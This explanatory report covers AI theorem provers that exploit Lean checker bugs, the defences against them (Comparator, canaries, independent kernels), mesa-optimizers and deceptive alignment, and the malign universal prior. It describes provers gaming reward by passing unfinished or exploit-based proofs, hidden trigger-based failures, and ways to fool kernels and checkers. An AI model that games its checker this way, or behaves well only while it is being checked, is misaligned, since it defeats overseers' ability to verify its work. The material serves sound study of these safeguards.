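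In most of these cases, a person was involved in finding the bug. Stérin was looking for proofs of False, Hulin discovered a kernel bug with GPT-5.6 Sol's help, and Trail of Bits was testing a method of code review. Kumar published his "disproof" himself, and nothing in the developers' account suggests that it came from a prover in training. These cases are good evidence that current language models can help find serious bugs in proof assistants, but they are not evidence that a prover will use such bugs when asked for an honest proof.

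There is little public evidence of the latter. For Lean, almost all of it comes from one model, the small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Rute also recalled that an earlier prover, Graph2Tac, could use a contradictory axiom its developers had overlooked, but that flaw was in the supplied axioms. Outside Lean, the Dafny model that Ma and colleagues trained also tried to use an unproved assumption, but their audit rejected it.

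Ammanamanchi and colleagues go much further, claiming that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. One model is too little evidence for a claim about every loophole. The large DeepSeek model received the same kind of reward, and its 49 PutnamBench proofs all passed an independent check. The claim is more plausible for easy exploits. Training can reinforce only what the model tries, and "apply?" is a tactic that appears in normal use of Lean. Zhu remarked that a model needs to write it only once to find the exploit. The kernel bugs of July 2026 required a metaprogram and an unusual definition, which a prover is much less likely to produce by chance.

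More capable provers may not need to rely on chance. If a model can help a person find a kernel bug, a similar model could in principle find one during training, particularly if its task is impossible and it can run its own code. Laboratories hold the training logs that would best show whether this has happened, but they rarely publish them. The DeepSeek case became public only because the company printed two of the faulty proofs and released the small model, so outsiders could test both.

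## What makes a checker and a specification harder to fool?

Anyone who receives a Lean proof from an untrusted source needs to know that it proves the theorem they asked for, uses no unwanted axioms and passes the kernel. Compiling without errors doesn't establish any of this. Lean's developers therefore recommend checking such proofs with a separate program, Comparator, which they wrote for a series of mathematics competitions between AI systems. Every solution on Lean's leaderboard for AI provers must also pass Comparator.

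### How Comparator checks a proof

The user writes a challenge file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. The prover supplies a solution file that contains the same theorem with a proof. The documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, describes what happens next:

1. Comparator compiles the challenge file in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a running program can change on the computer. It then exports the definitions, statements and proof terms as text.
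2. It compiles and exports the solution in the same way. If the solution contains metaprograms, they run inside the sandbox.
3. It compares the two exports, and rejects the solution if the theorem or any definition used in its statement has changed.
4. It rejects the solution if the proof uses an axiom that the user has not allowed. The sample settings allow only Lean's three standard axioms.
5. It runs the exported solution through the kernel, and through the independent kernel nanoda if the user has chosen that option.

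These steps would have stopped most of the false acceptances in Lean described so far. DeepSeek's unfinished proofs were either missing from Lean's record of theorems or depended on the placeholder's axiom. The file that changed the meaning of the square root symbol would have produced a different statement from the one in the challenge. Trail of Bits' short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem needed an extra axiom.

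Comparator's guarantee holds only if the challenge file and everything it imports are trustworthy. The user must also not have compiled the solution outside the sandbox beforehand, because a malicious solution could have altered the challenge file. The solution must not be able to escape the sandbox, and the kernel must be correct. With nanoda turned on as a second kernel, only one of the two has to be correct.

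Comparator also cannot check whether the challenge states the right problem, which matters most when the prover has to fill in a definition. Suppose the challenge is to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The prover must supply an answer and show that the hypothesis holds exactly when the answer does. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but the prover could give the Riemann hypothesis itself, which would make the proof trivial. According to the documentation, every solution that fills in a definition therefore needs an additional check, possibly by a human.

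### SafeVerify's weakness

SafeVerify, which confirmed DeepSeek's 49 PutnamBench proofs, also compares a solution with a reference statement, but it reads Lean's compiled files instead of a text export. Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, posted a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed SafeVerify and used only one standard axiom. The compiled file contained a malformed value that the kernel handled incorrectly. Comparator rejected the proof because exporting the value as text turned it into an ordinary one, which broke the argument.

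SafeVerify's maintainer released a fix within six hours. The program should already have rejected the kind of definition used in the attack, but it checked for it at the wrong stage. Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, warned that similar attacks would almost certainly work against any checker that loads compiled files from an attacker. Loading such a file puts data chosen by the attacker into the checker's memory. SafeVerify's fix blocks one attack of this kind, while Comparator avoids the whole class by never loading the solution's compiled file.

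### Are two kernels better than one?

If two kernels each wrongly pass one bad proof in 1,000, and their errors are independent, only one bad proof in a million passes both. But if a tenth of the bad proofs that pass one kernel also pass the other, one in 10,000 passes both.

Checkers are likely to share some errors. *Checker "lean4lean"*, a page in the Lean Kernel Arena, warns that lean4lean's code derives directly from the official kernel and probably has some of the same bugs. Developers who write a kernel from scratch may also copy the official kernel's mistakes, because they have little else to follow.

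A search weakens the protection even when the kernels' errors are independent. Ten million random bad proofs would almost certainly include one that passes both kernels, and a targeted search could need far fewer. If the search receives each kernel's verdict separately, it can spend about 1,000 tries finding a proof that fools one kernel, then vary that proof until it also fools the other. This takes about 2,000 tries instead of a million, provided the variations still fool the first kernel and fool the second at the usual rate. Kumar's Collatz "disproof" confirms that one proof can pass two kernels by exploiting unrelated bugs.

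In *Lean Kernel Arena*, Breitner (2026) announced a public test that gives every kernel the same exported proofs, some valid and some invalid. Writing the tests soon exposed faults in nanoda and lean4lean. The Arena had five checkers in February 2026 and listed 36 entries by late November, when it ran them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Eleven entries, including the official kernel, judged all 247 correctly. Another 16 accepted no invalid proofs but rejected some valid ones or declined some tests. The remaining nine accepted at least one invalid proof.

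| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected, of 97 | Invalid proofs passed | Valid proofs passed, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, version 4.35.0 | 97 | 0 | 150 |
| nanoda | 97 | 0 | 148 |
| lean4lean | 97 | 0 | 143 |
| vow-lean-kernel | 84 | 2 | 116 |
| nanoclo-fortran | 91 | 6 | 148 |

The numbers in a row may not add up to the number of tests, because a checker can decline a test, crash or run out of time. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes that checker as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but it passed two invalid proofs. Wrong rejections also create work, because when kernels disagree about a proof, someone has to find out which is wrong. The seven valid proofs that lean4lean rejected include a large one about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations.

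The errors in the Arena do not look independent. The nine entries made 29 wrong acceptances in total, and six entries accepted the same invalid proof. If the 29 errors had fallen at random across the 97 tests, the chance of six falling on the same test would be below one in 10,000. Some entries appear to be versions of the same program, which may partly explain the overlap. That proof may also be harder to judge than most.

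A kernel that rejects all 97 invalid proofs could still accept a new kind of exploit. Even if those proofs were a random sample of all bad proofs, a perfect score would show, with 95% confidence, only that the kernel's error rate was below about 3%. The actual evidence is weaker because the proofs aren't a random sample, and developers can download all of them and adjust a kernel until it passes.

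### What verified checkers have proved

Developers can try to prove that a checker follows the rules of its logic, rather than rely on tests. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, describes a partial proof of this kind for lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean itself. It covers the main functions that work out an expression's type, simplify it and decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. Any answer these functions return is correct under a formal version of Lean's rules.

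This result holds for a fixed set of definitions and still depends on unproved claims. One is that an expression cannot have two essentially different types. Carneiro had published a proof of this, but later found an error. The verification also does not cover the step that adds new definitions and theorems, and the kernel is unusable without that step.

Inductive types are another gap. A user defines one by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. In a nested inductive type, the new type appears inside an existing one, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The official kernel's bug in the Collatz case was in its handling of nested inductive types, and lean4lean had the same bug in a part the proof did not cover.

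Even an unfinished verification can reveal bugs. While trying to prove a theorem about a number that Lean's kernel stores with each expression, Carneiro found an overflow that made a contradiction provable. Lean's developers stopped the overflow from allowing a contradiction, but Carneiro writes that the proof about lean4lean still relies on an unsound assumption about the same number.

Candle, a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light, is further along. Its developers, including Kumar, proved that every theorem its machine code produces is valid in higher-order logic, the logic HOL Light uses. But Candle does not check Lean proofs, and Lean's logic is more complicated. Even completing lean4lean's verification would not show that Lean's rules are free of contradiction, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

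### Safeguards during training

A model trained against a checker may find bugs that nobody has thought to test for. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025), a forum member who maintains SafeVerify, pointed out that the usual training method rewards a prover for breaking the checker but does not alert the developers when this happens. The same work proposed several ways to detect such failures.

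Developers can test the checker by including canaries, statements they know to be false, among the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the checker or its setup is faulty. Developers can also include both a statement and its negation. They do not need to know which is true, because accepted proofs of both reveal the fault. Like Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, which checks an answer again on a renamed copy of the task, this second method compares two verdicts and works without access to the model's reasoning.

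Canaries work only if the model uses the exploit on them. Jason Rute noted that a language model might not try to prove an obviously false statement, so canaries have to be false statements that look plausible. Developers also need enough of them. If a model uses an exploit on 1% of the canaries it attempts, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 canaries will reveal it, but less than a 1% chance that none of 500 will.

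GasStationManager also worried that discarding the models caught by canaries might leave those that had "evolved" to avoid the traps, but was unsure whether this would happen in practice. Suppose 90 of 100 trained models use no exploit, eight use one that the canaries always catch, and two use one that works only on statements that aren't canaries. Discarding the eight reduces the share of cheating models from 10% to about 2%, but the canaries cannot detect the remaining two.

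The selection is much more dangerous if a developer keeps training new models until one passes, because the canaries then become another check for the search to get past. If one model in 1,000 uses no exploit, two use an exploit that the canaries miss, and the canaries catch the rest, two-thirds of the models that pass will be cheating. Developers can reduce this effect by repairing the checker when a canary raises an alarm, and by reserving some canaries for a final test that does not influence training.

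Rute suggested using a fast checker during training and reserving a stricter one for final results. The model would then get no reward during training for exploiting bugs that only the stricter checker has, but an exploit that works on both would still pass.

GasStationManager's other proposal was to have a second language model read each accepted proof without access to Lean and estimate the probability that it is valid. Training would reward the second model using a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the model the highest expected reward when it reports its true estimate.

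In an informal test, GasStationManager showed DeepSeek's unfinished miniF2F proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both flagged that the "apply?" step left the argument unfinished, but o3 also reported nonexistent errors, and Opus 4 missed real ones. Both then rejected a different DeepSeek proof that had passed the proof checkers, because they could not follow its compressed steps. They did better on a few other proofs.

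When GasStationManager asked the models to check only the outline of each proof, both approved the outline of the unfinished proof, even though its main intermediate claim is false as written. The models apparently judged the familiar inequality instead of the formal statement. People miss misformalisations in the same way. The test was very small and newer models would probably do better, but a reader that makes this mistake would not catch a prover that exploits it.

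### How to test a specification

A perfect checker will still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Before the search starts, people can look for errors in a specification by testing what it allows and what follows from it.

Mutation testing checks whether a specification rejects faulty programs. Testers introduce small errors into a correct program and check each altered version against the specification. An altered sorting routine might drop the last element of the list. If the specification requires only ordered output, this version passes, which shows that a condition is missing. Mutation testing finds only the gaps that the chosen changes expose. For example, changes that affect only the output would not have revealed that *Vero*'s specifications ignored running time.

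A useful test for a theorem is to prove that all its hypotheses can be true together, usually by giving an example. Nobody could do this for mathd_algebra_275, because its hypothesis amounts to 1 = 1/5. A prover can also try to prove both the conclusion and its negation from the same hypotheses. If both attempts succeed, the hypotheses contradict each other. Finding an example rules out contradictory hypotheses but not other errors. For example, the faulty version of Erdős problem 728 had no contradiction, but it allowed a trivial solution.

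Trying to prove simple facts that should follow from a specification also helps expose errors in it. The Formal Conjectures definition of polynomials with only odd coefficients should have included x + 1, but an attempt to prove that it did would have failed. The specification for sorting a list and removing duplicates should imply that the input [1] gives the output [1]. That proof would fail because the specification also allows an empty list as the output.

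Someone still has to choose these consequences and read the definitions. With Comparator, the reviewer needs to read only the challenge file and the definitions its statement depends on, even if the proof runs to millions of lines. If a statement uses 50 definitions, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, a reviewer who finds nine out of ten errors reduces the chance of at least one error from about 40% to about 5%. Reviewers may do worse on errors that experts commonly overlook, such as those caused by Lean's rules for division.

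### A wager on the next false proof

In September 2026, two formal methods specialists bet $256 on whether a false AI-generated Lean proof would survive expert scrutiny within a year. To count, the proof must pass Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss it on the Lean community's forum, then take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. The flaw may be a misformalisation or an exploit of Lean itself. The loser will pay a charity of the winner's choice.

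The bettor who expects such a proof has about eight years of experience with formal methods and works in computer security. He argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on Lean proofs, and that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. He thinks this may already have happened, because it is unclear whether people found all of Lean's recent soundness bugs deliberately or whether models exposed some by cheating. He has also learned from attacks on computer hardware not to assume that any system is completely secure.

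His opponent, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects models to cheat and more soundness bugs to appear, but he thinks experts would find the flaw within 48 hours. Lean gives them many ways to inspect a proof, and an exploit that fools one may not fool another. The faulty definition from the Collatz case, for example, fooled the official kernel but would not have passed Lean's front end. Code that changes how Lean reads a file must use distinctive commands, which reviewers can search for. Comparator's text export lets them study a suspicious proof without running the attacker's code.

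His case is stronger for exploits than for misformalisations, because misformalisations need no unusual code and can pass every kernel. He admits he has given misformalisations less attention. He also worries that a model could hide an exploit in 100 million lines of proof, far more than people could read in two days.

The Collatz "disproof" appeared before the wager and does not count toward it. The bettor who expects a false proof to survive says that everyone who reviewed the disproof could tell it was cheating. The bet runs until September 2027, and its terms require someone to discover the flaw, so the bettor who trusts the experts would win if a false proof fooled everyone until then.

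## Can the program that wins the search be an optimiser with a goal of its own?

A checker examines a program's outputs, or a proof about them, but not how the program produces them. An embedded optimiser produces its outputs by running its own search, which may optimise for something other than what the specification describes.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out this argument in detail. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. This definition depends on the system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself does none. If the program found by a search is itself an optimiser,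 they call it a mesa-optimizer.

### Why a search might select another search

A program can store its answers or work them out when needed. Suppose solving a maze takes 1,000 left-or-right choices, so that storing the path takes 1,000 bits per maze. A routine that searches any maze for a path might take 5,000 bits, however many mazes there are. A preference for short programs would then favour storing the paths for up to four mazes and the search routine for six or more. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if a maze is long enough, the search routine is shorter than the stored path even for that one maze.

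Selection for performance can have the same effect, which Hubinger and colleagues illustrate with a toy model. They measure optimisation in bits, each of which halves the set of possible policies, or rules for how to act. The outer search has P bits to spend on N situations that each need a different policy. Finding a program that can itself supply x bits of optimisation in any situation costs f(x) bits. The outer search divides the rest among the N situations, so each one receives

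(P - f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is √x. With ten situations, tuning the program in advance provides 1,000 bits for each, and the best mixture of tuning and inner search adds only 2.5 bits. With 200 situations, tuning provides 50 bits for each, while spending everything on an inner search provides 100. The model exaggerates the advantage of searching because it assumes the situations have nothing in common. In practice, tuning for one often helps with others. Hubinger and colleagues also note that a few fixed rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so searching would gain nothing there.

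Neither kind of selection determines what the inner search looks for. In another of their examples, a program learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. Behaviour in these mazes cannot distinguish a program that looks for doors from one that looks for red things, because both could behave identically. In a maze with a blue door and a red vase, the program that looks for red things would still navigate well, but it would go to the vase.

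### From "daemons" to mesa-optimizers

Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Optimization daemons* presented an earlier version of the idea. The LessWrong Wiki page of the same name dates the article to about 2016 and reports that Wei Dai had raised something similar before. Arbital's main example is natural selection, which favoured DNA that copied itself and eventually produced humans, who can pursue goals unrelated to copying their DNA.

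Arbital proposes that at least one of four conditions should hold wherever an AI system applies optimisation: the optimisation is too weak to create an optimiser, the set of candidates is too limited to contain one, the AI understands the problem well enough to avoid creating one, or any optimisers it creates share its goals and safety properties. An unrestricted search over all programs cannot meet the second condition, because its candidates include every optimiser anyone could write.

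Hubinger and colleagues replaced "daemon" with "mesa-optimizer" because the older term came from discussions of humans and evolution and suggested a humanlike mind. They also stress that a mesa-optimizer is the neural network itself, when the algorithm it runs is a search, rather than a small agent hiding inside the network.

### Three separate claims

The worry combines three claims that need different evidence:

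- **The program searches.** A chess program does this openly, and it is often the intended solution.
- **The program has a different goal.** The maze program that looks for red things is an example. It hides nothing, and a test with a blue door would expose it.
- **The program behaves well because people are selecting it.** Such a program must represent the fact that its behaviour during the check affects what happens to it afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. Adding ordinary tests may not expose it, because the program has a reason to pass those too.

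A program can search without having the wrong goal, and it can have the wrong goal without knowing that anyone is checking it.

### A program that fails on one rare input

Testing cannot rule out a program that behaves well until it receives a particular signal. In the discussion of Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), one reply describes a model that performs perfectly in training but acts catastrophically when given a factorisation of RSA-2048. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody is known to have found.

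A sorting program could contain the same kind of trap. It would sort every list correctly unless the list contained two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048, in which case it would return an empty list. The program can check for such a pair by multiplying the numbers two at a time, but testers would have to factor RSA-2048 to construct one, so they could run the program on a trillion lists and find nothing wrong. Even a much simpler signal would be hard to find by chance. If the signal were one particular 64-bit number, the chance of it appearing among a billion random 64-bit numbers would be about one in 18 billion.

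A search that tries shorter programs first would probably return the ordinary sorting routine rather than the RSA-2048 program, because the exception adds about 2,000 bits without helping the program pass the check. But an embedded optimiser would not need separate code for the exception. If it behaved well only to pass the check, it could depart from the specification whenever it inferred that the check was over.

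Requiring a proof that the program meets the full sorting specification on every input removes the trap without anyone having to find the bad input. This also holds if the program contains an optimiser, as long as the program runs as modelled.

The protection is weaker when people prove less than they want. If they prove only that the output is in order, the program with the RSA-2048 exception passes. A specification can also leave the program a choice. Suppose a delivery planner must find a route to the destination that avoids closed roads, and 1,024 routes qualify. The proof guarantees that the planner will choose one of them, but not which one. That leaves ten bits of freedom per delivery, or 10,000 bits over 1,000 deliveries, which a planner with another goal could use without violating the specification.

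### Can the smallest circuit contain an embedded optimiser?

In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano asked whether selecting for efficiency would be enough to exclude these programs, which he still called daemons. Specifically, he asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) that solves a problem could be a daemon. He was convinced that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, which uses the universal prior, but suspected that selecting only for computational efficiency would avoid them.

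He reasoned that a daemon has to work out whether to do the task well, and a smaller circuit could skip this step. Suppose a circuit has a million gates, and 10,000 of them compute whether to predict well. If their output is "yes" on every input that matters, a constant "yes" could replace them. The remaining 990,000 gates would solve the problem equally well, so the original circuit was not the smallest.

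This is hard to prove, because the gates that make the decision may be inseparable from those that perform the task. Christiano considered a daemon that someone has obfuscated cryptographically, so that no efficient procedure can turn the circuit into a smaller one that does the same job. A smaller circuit might still exist, but the obfuscation blocks the most obvious kind of proof. He thought the question had little practical importance in itself, since almost all realistic learning procedures strongly favour simplicity, but he hoped that answering it would help with more important questions.

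*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that the smallest circuit can behave deceptively. Here, "deceptive" covers any malign failure to generalise as intended. Hubinger begins with a set of tasks, such as classifying an image using the training examples supplied with it. He makes two assumptions:

1. The smallest circuit that achieves an average score of at least B across the set works by learning. For each task, it searches for a good policy and then runs it.
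2. On at least one task in the set, the policy it finds is deceptive.

He then combines the tasks into one larger task, which begins by choosing one of the originals at random with equal probability. A circuit's expected score on the combined task equals its average score across the set:

V(combined) = (1/n) × (V₁ + V₂ + ... + Vₙ)

The requirement to score at least B is therefore the same in both cases, and so is the smallest circuit that meets it. That circuit behaves deceptively on one of the original tasks, so it also behaves deceptively when that task comes up in the combined one. The combined task is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

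Christiano's intuition fails here because making the learning circuit small does not make the policies it finds small. A learner with very few gates might select policies for their simplicity, even if those policies spend a long time reasoning. Hubinger notes that the circuit is in some sense directed at solving each problem correctly, but the harm comes from the policies its inner search finds.

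The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. As one commenter pointed out, it never uses the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any other property, such as "prints the letter Q". It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has a property on one of them, then a single task has a smallest circuit with that property. It does not show that any such set exists or estimate how common these tasks are. Hubinger also states that the example does not carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning systems.

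Another commenter questioned the assumption that the smallest circuit would learn at all. People use machine learning because they do not know how to write the policy directly, but the smallest circuit could have the answers built in. Hubinger replied that building them in takes more gates as the number of tasks grows. If each stored policy takes 1,000 gates and a general learner takes a million, the learner is smaller once there are more than 1,000 tasks. The commenter thought that a combination of good heuristics might still be smaller than both. Nobody in the discussion identified a real set of tasks for which the smallest circuit is known to learn.

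### Search inside trained networks

Researchers have looked for search algorithms that neural networks learned without being programmed to use them. One network they have studied is part of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines the network with a hand-written tree search. The network can also choose a move without that tree search, in a single pass through its layers. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether this pass includes information about future moves.

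Cruz ran the network on a chess puzzle, then replaced its internal values for one square with those from a slightly altered board. If this made the right move much less likely, the network had been using information stored at that square. Replacing the values for squares where the player's later moves would land often had a large effect. The effect reached the fifth move, counting both players' moves, and there was weaker evidence for the seventh. When Cruz disrupted the values for squares involved in one line of play, the network often switched to an alternative line. The results varied greatly with the type of position, so the network does not appear to use a uniform search.

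The evidence is clearer for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of its rules. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read from the network's internal values where it would later push each box. The classifiers revealed paths that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The network abandoned some paths that turned out to be blocked, and when the researchers altered the stored plan, the network's behaviour changed accordingly.

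Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the mechanism in a network with the same kind of architecture. They found that 59 of its 96 memory channels stored planned movements, mostly one direction per channel. Erasing the values these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The network's weights extended each path one square at a time and sent negative values back from obstacles, which erased the last steps of a blocked path. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but strengthening these weights by a factor of 1.4 helped it solve a 40-by-40 level.

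Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, and that this network's learned values differ from its training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the internal values that represent paths do not include path length. The network usually takes short paths anyway, because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers call this mismatch benign. The network still pushes boxes onto targets, and nothing in their analysis indicates that it represents its own training or tries to influence it. The study is strong evidence that trained networks can search, but it doesn't show a program passing a check while pursuing an unrelated goal.

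Even when a network contains a search, the result may not determine its output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 chess puzzles in which an intermediate layer of Leela's network had the right move but the final output was different. The look-ahead still worked in these positions, but the last layers usually replaced a sacrifice or other forcing move with a safer one. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the right move than after the one it chose. Adjusting the network's internal values to reduce the preference for safety recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. An argument that assumes a single optimiser consistently pursuing one goal does not fit this network well.

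Language models provide more limited evidence. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that larger ones planned more, for example by representing a word before writing it. The models did not use one general planning mechanism for every task. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information about future output that researchers can detect inside a model from information that influences what the model writes, and only the second kind shows that the model is using a plan.

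A written plan is also weak evidence of an internal search. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined a language model trained by reinforcement learning on a board game with Xs and Os. In one case, the model wrote a plan that covered the opponent's reply and ended with the best move, but it misdescribed the board in the same text. According to the paper, this suggests that the model was responding to features of the prompt instead of searching from an accurate picture of the game.

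Whether training can reach a search algorithm is a separate question, because half a search routine may be useless. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that it can in one setting, where ordinary training on carefully chosen examples of step-by-step reasoning teaches a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to search a graph. In the construction, a network with k layers looks ahead 1 + 2^(k - 3) steps, or nine steps for six layers and 33 for eight. The examples demonstrate the search, so the proof does not show that a network would discover it unaided.

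All this evidence supports the claim that trained networks can search, but it does not show that they acquire substantially different goals or that they behave well because people are selecting them.

### Would an embedded optimiser be too long or too slow?

A program with a goal other than the task has to represent that goal, compute that passing the check will serve it, and then still do the task. A program that only does the task skips the first two steps, so selection for efficiency might eliminate embedded optimisers without anyone having to look for them.

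This objection is strongest when selection favours speed. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favour heuristics prepared in advance over search at run time. A speed prior, which gives more weight to fast programs, applies such a penalty. Hubinger also accepts that a deceptive program loses time by checking whether training is over. His argument about minimal circuits shows only that this penalty may not carry over to programs that an inner search finds.

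The objection may fail when selection favours short programs. Suppose that describing what people want takes 10,000 bits, while describing some other goal takes 100. Two programs might use the same general search routine and differ only in their goals. If the program with the shorter goal can infer during training that it should pass the check, it will be 9,900 bits shorter, minus any extra bits needed for that inference. For sorting, the intended condition and an ordinary routine are both short, so there is little to save. The argument is more plausible for a broad task whose intended goal is long and complicated, provided the program can learn enough about the check at run time.

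### How many goals would pass?

Another argument for expecting the wrong goal is that programs with many different goals could pass the check, and only one of those goals is the intended one. However, the number of goals alone does not determine how likely the search is to find each of them.

Suppose the intended goal is to reach doors, and 1,000 other goals have the form "reach doors until a certain signal appears, then do something else". A search equally likely to choose any of the 1,001 goals would choose the intended one about 0.1% of the time. If the search instead weights goals by 2^(-length), and each exception adds 20 bits, then each alternative has about a millionth of the intended goal's weight, and the search chooses the intended goal about 99.9% of the time. But if there were also a compatible goal ten bits shorter than the intended one, as "reach red things" might be in some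 programming language, the search would choose that goal about 99.9% of the time.

Counting the possible goals therefore doesn't give the probability that the program has the wrong one. For neural networks, the likelihood of each goal depends on the architecture, the training data and the training method, and nobody knows how to calculate it. But passing a test is not evidence for the intended goal over another that was equally certain to pass. To distinguish them, testers need an input on which the two goals lead to different behaviour, such as a maze with a blue door. Even then, a program that behaves well because it recognises the test may head for the blue door too.

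## Why is the universal prior said to be malign?

Solomonoff's universal prior treats prediction as an unrestricted search over all the programs a computer can run. The only check is whether a program's output has matched the data so far. Every program that passes contributes to the next prediction, with shorter programs counting for more. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that much of this weight may belong to programs that simulate universes whose inhabitants match the data so that they can later mislead the people who rely on the predictions. A prior with this fault is called malign.

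### How the universal prior works

Ray Solomonoff published the theory in 1964. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain it with a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, which receives random bits as its input. If a coin toss decides each bit, a particular program of a given length appears with probability 2^(-length). The universal probability of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

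M(x) = sum of 2^(-length(p)) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

A program is minimal if removing bits from its end would stop it from producing x. This condition prevents the sum from counting the same program repeatedly with useless bits added. The program may continue printing after x, and it need not halt.

To predict the next bit, the predictor compares M(x0) with M(x1), the weights of the two possible continuations. Suppose the data so far are 010101 and only two programs match them. A 10-bit program keeps alternating, and a 14-bit program prints 1 forever after this point. The shorter program has 16 times the weight, so the predictor gives the next bit a 94% chance of being 0. If it is 0, the predictor permanently discards the 14-bit program.

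### Why it became an ideal of induction

M also has a second form, which is equivalent up to a constant factor. It is a weighted average of the predictions of all computable sources of data, including random ones. (Strictly, it covers a slightly larger class.) A source μ has weight 2^(-K(μ)), where K(μ), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that describes it. No term in the average is negative, so the whole is at least as large as any one term:

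M(x) ≥ c · 2^(-K(μ)) · μ(x)

The constant c does not depend on x. This property, called dominance, means that the universal prior never gives the data much less probability than the true source does. How much less depends on the source's complexity, not on the amount of data.

For a source without randomness, dominance limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the data. That program always matches, so M(x) never falls below 2^(-1000). Each time the predictor favours the wrong bit, programs holding at least half of the remaining weight fail, so M(x) falls by at least half. This can happen at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence is. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* likewise puts the number of errors on the order of the source's complexity.

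For random sources, the corresponding bound applies to the squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones. Their expected sum over the whole infinite sequence is at most K(μ) ln 2, which is about 693 for a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits. Because the sum is finite, the differences must shrink towards zero. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result justifying the method for long sequences of low complexity.

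These results made the universal prior an ideal of induction because the predictor only has to know in advance that some program describes the source. Rathmanner and Hutter add the philosophical reason that the prior follows Epicurus in keeping every explanation that fits the data, and William of Ockham in preferring simple ones. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) also shows that the prior's error bounds are at least as good as those of any computable mixture of hypotheses, up to an additive constant.

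No computer can calculate M exactly, although a program can approach its value from below. The bounds apply to the exact version. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a predictor can be extremely close to the universal one on average and still have a total error that grows exponentially with the source's complexity. Program lengths also depend on the choice of universal machine, but changing the machine alters each length by at most the size of an interpreter, a program that lets one machine run the other's code.

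More important for Christiano's argument, the total bound limits the number of errors but not when they happen, and even a few could be serious if they came at the wrong time. Hutter gives an example in which the bound allows almost a million errors. He calls that bound useless and proves a much tighter one on the errors still to come after the first observation.

### Christiano's argument

Suppose people have a predictor that uses the universal prior. They attach it to a camera, give it a long recording and base important decisions on its forecasts. The intended explanation of the recording is a program that simulates our universe and prints what the camera sees. Christiano argues that a very different program might have more weight:

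1. Some short programs are simple universes. A few laws and a starting state can produce a large and complicated world.
2. Some of these universes contain agents. The prior does not penalise running time, so life has as long as it needs to evolve, and agents who want resources tend to spread.
3. The agents can control an output channel. A program that simulates a universe must also specify which part of it to print, such as the state of one place at regular intervals. Agents who know their own laws of physics can work out which places would be simplest to specify, and write messages there.
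4. They can work out which data streams elsewhere guide important decisions. With enough computing power, they can simulate other universes and look for people who use the universal prior.
5. They copy one of those streams onto their channel. The program that simulates them then matches the data at every step and keeps its weight.
6. They depart from the stream when that serves them. At a decision they want to influence, they write a false continuation, and the predictor presents it as a forecast.

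The agents never see the printed output, so they have to guess which channel matters. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) shows how they could still influence it. The prior includes a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if not. People could control that output by moving iron. The program has very little weight because its rule is so arbitrary, but agents could look for simpler channels and write to many of them at once. Critics dispute several of these steps, and *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether the argument makes sense at all and lists some of the discussion since 2016.

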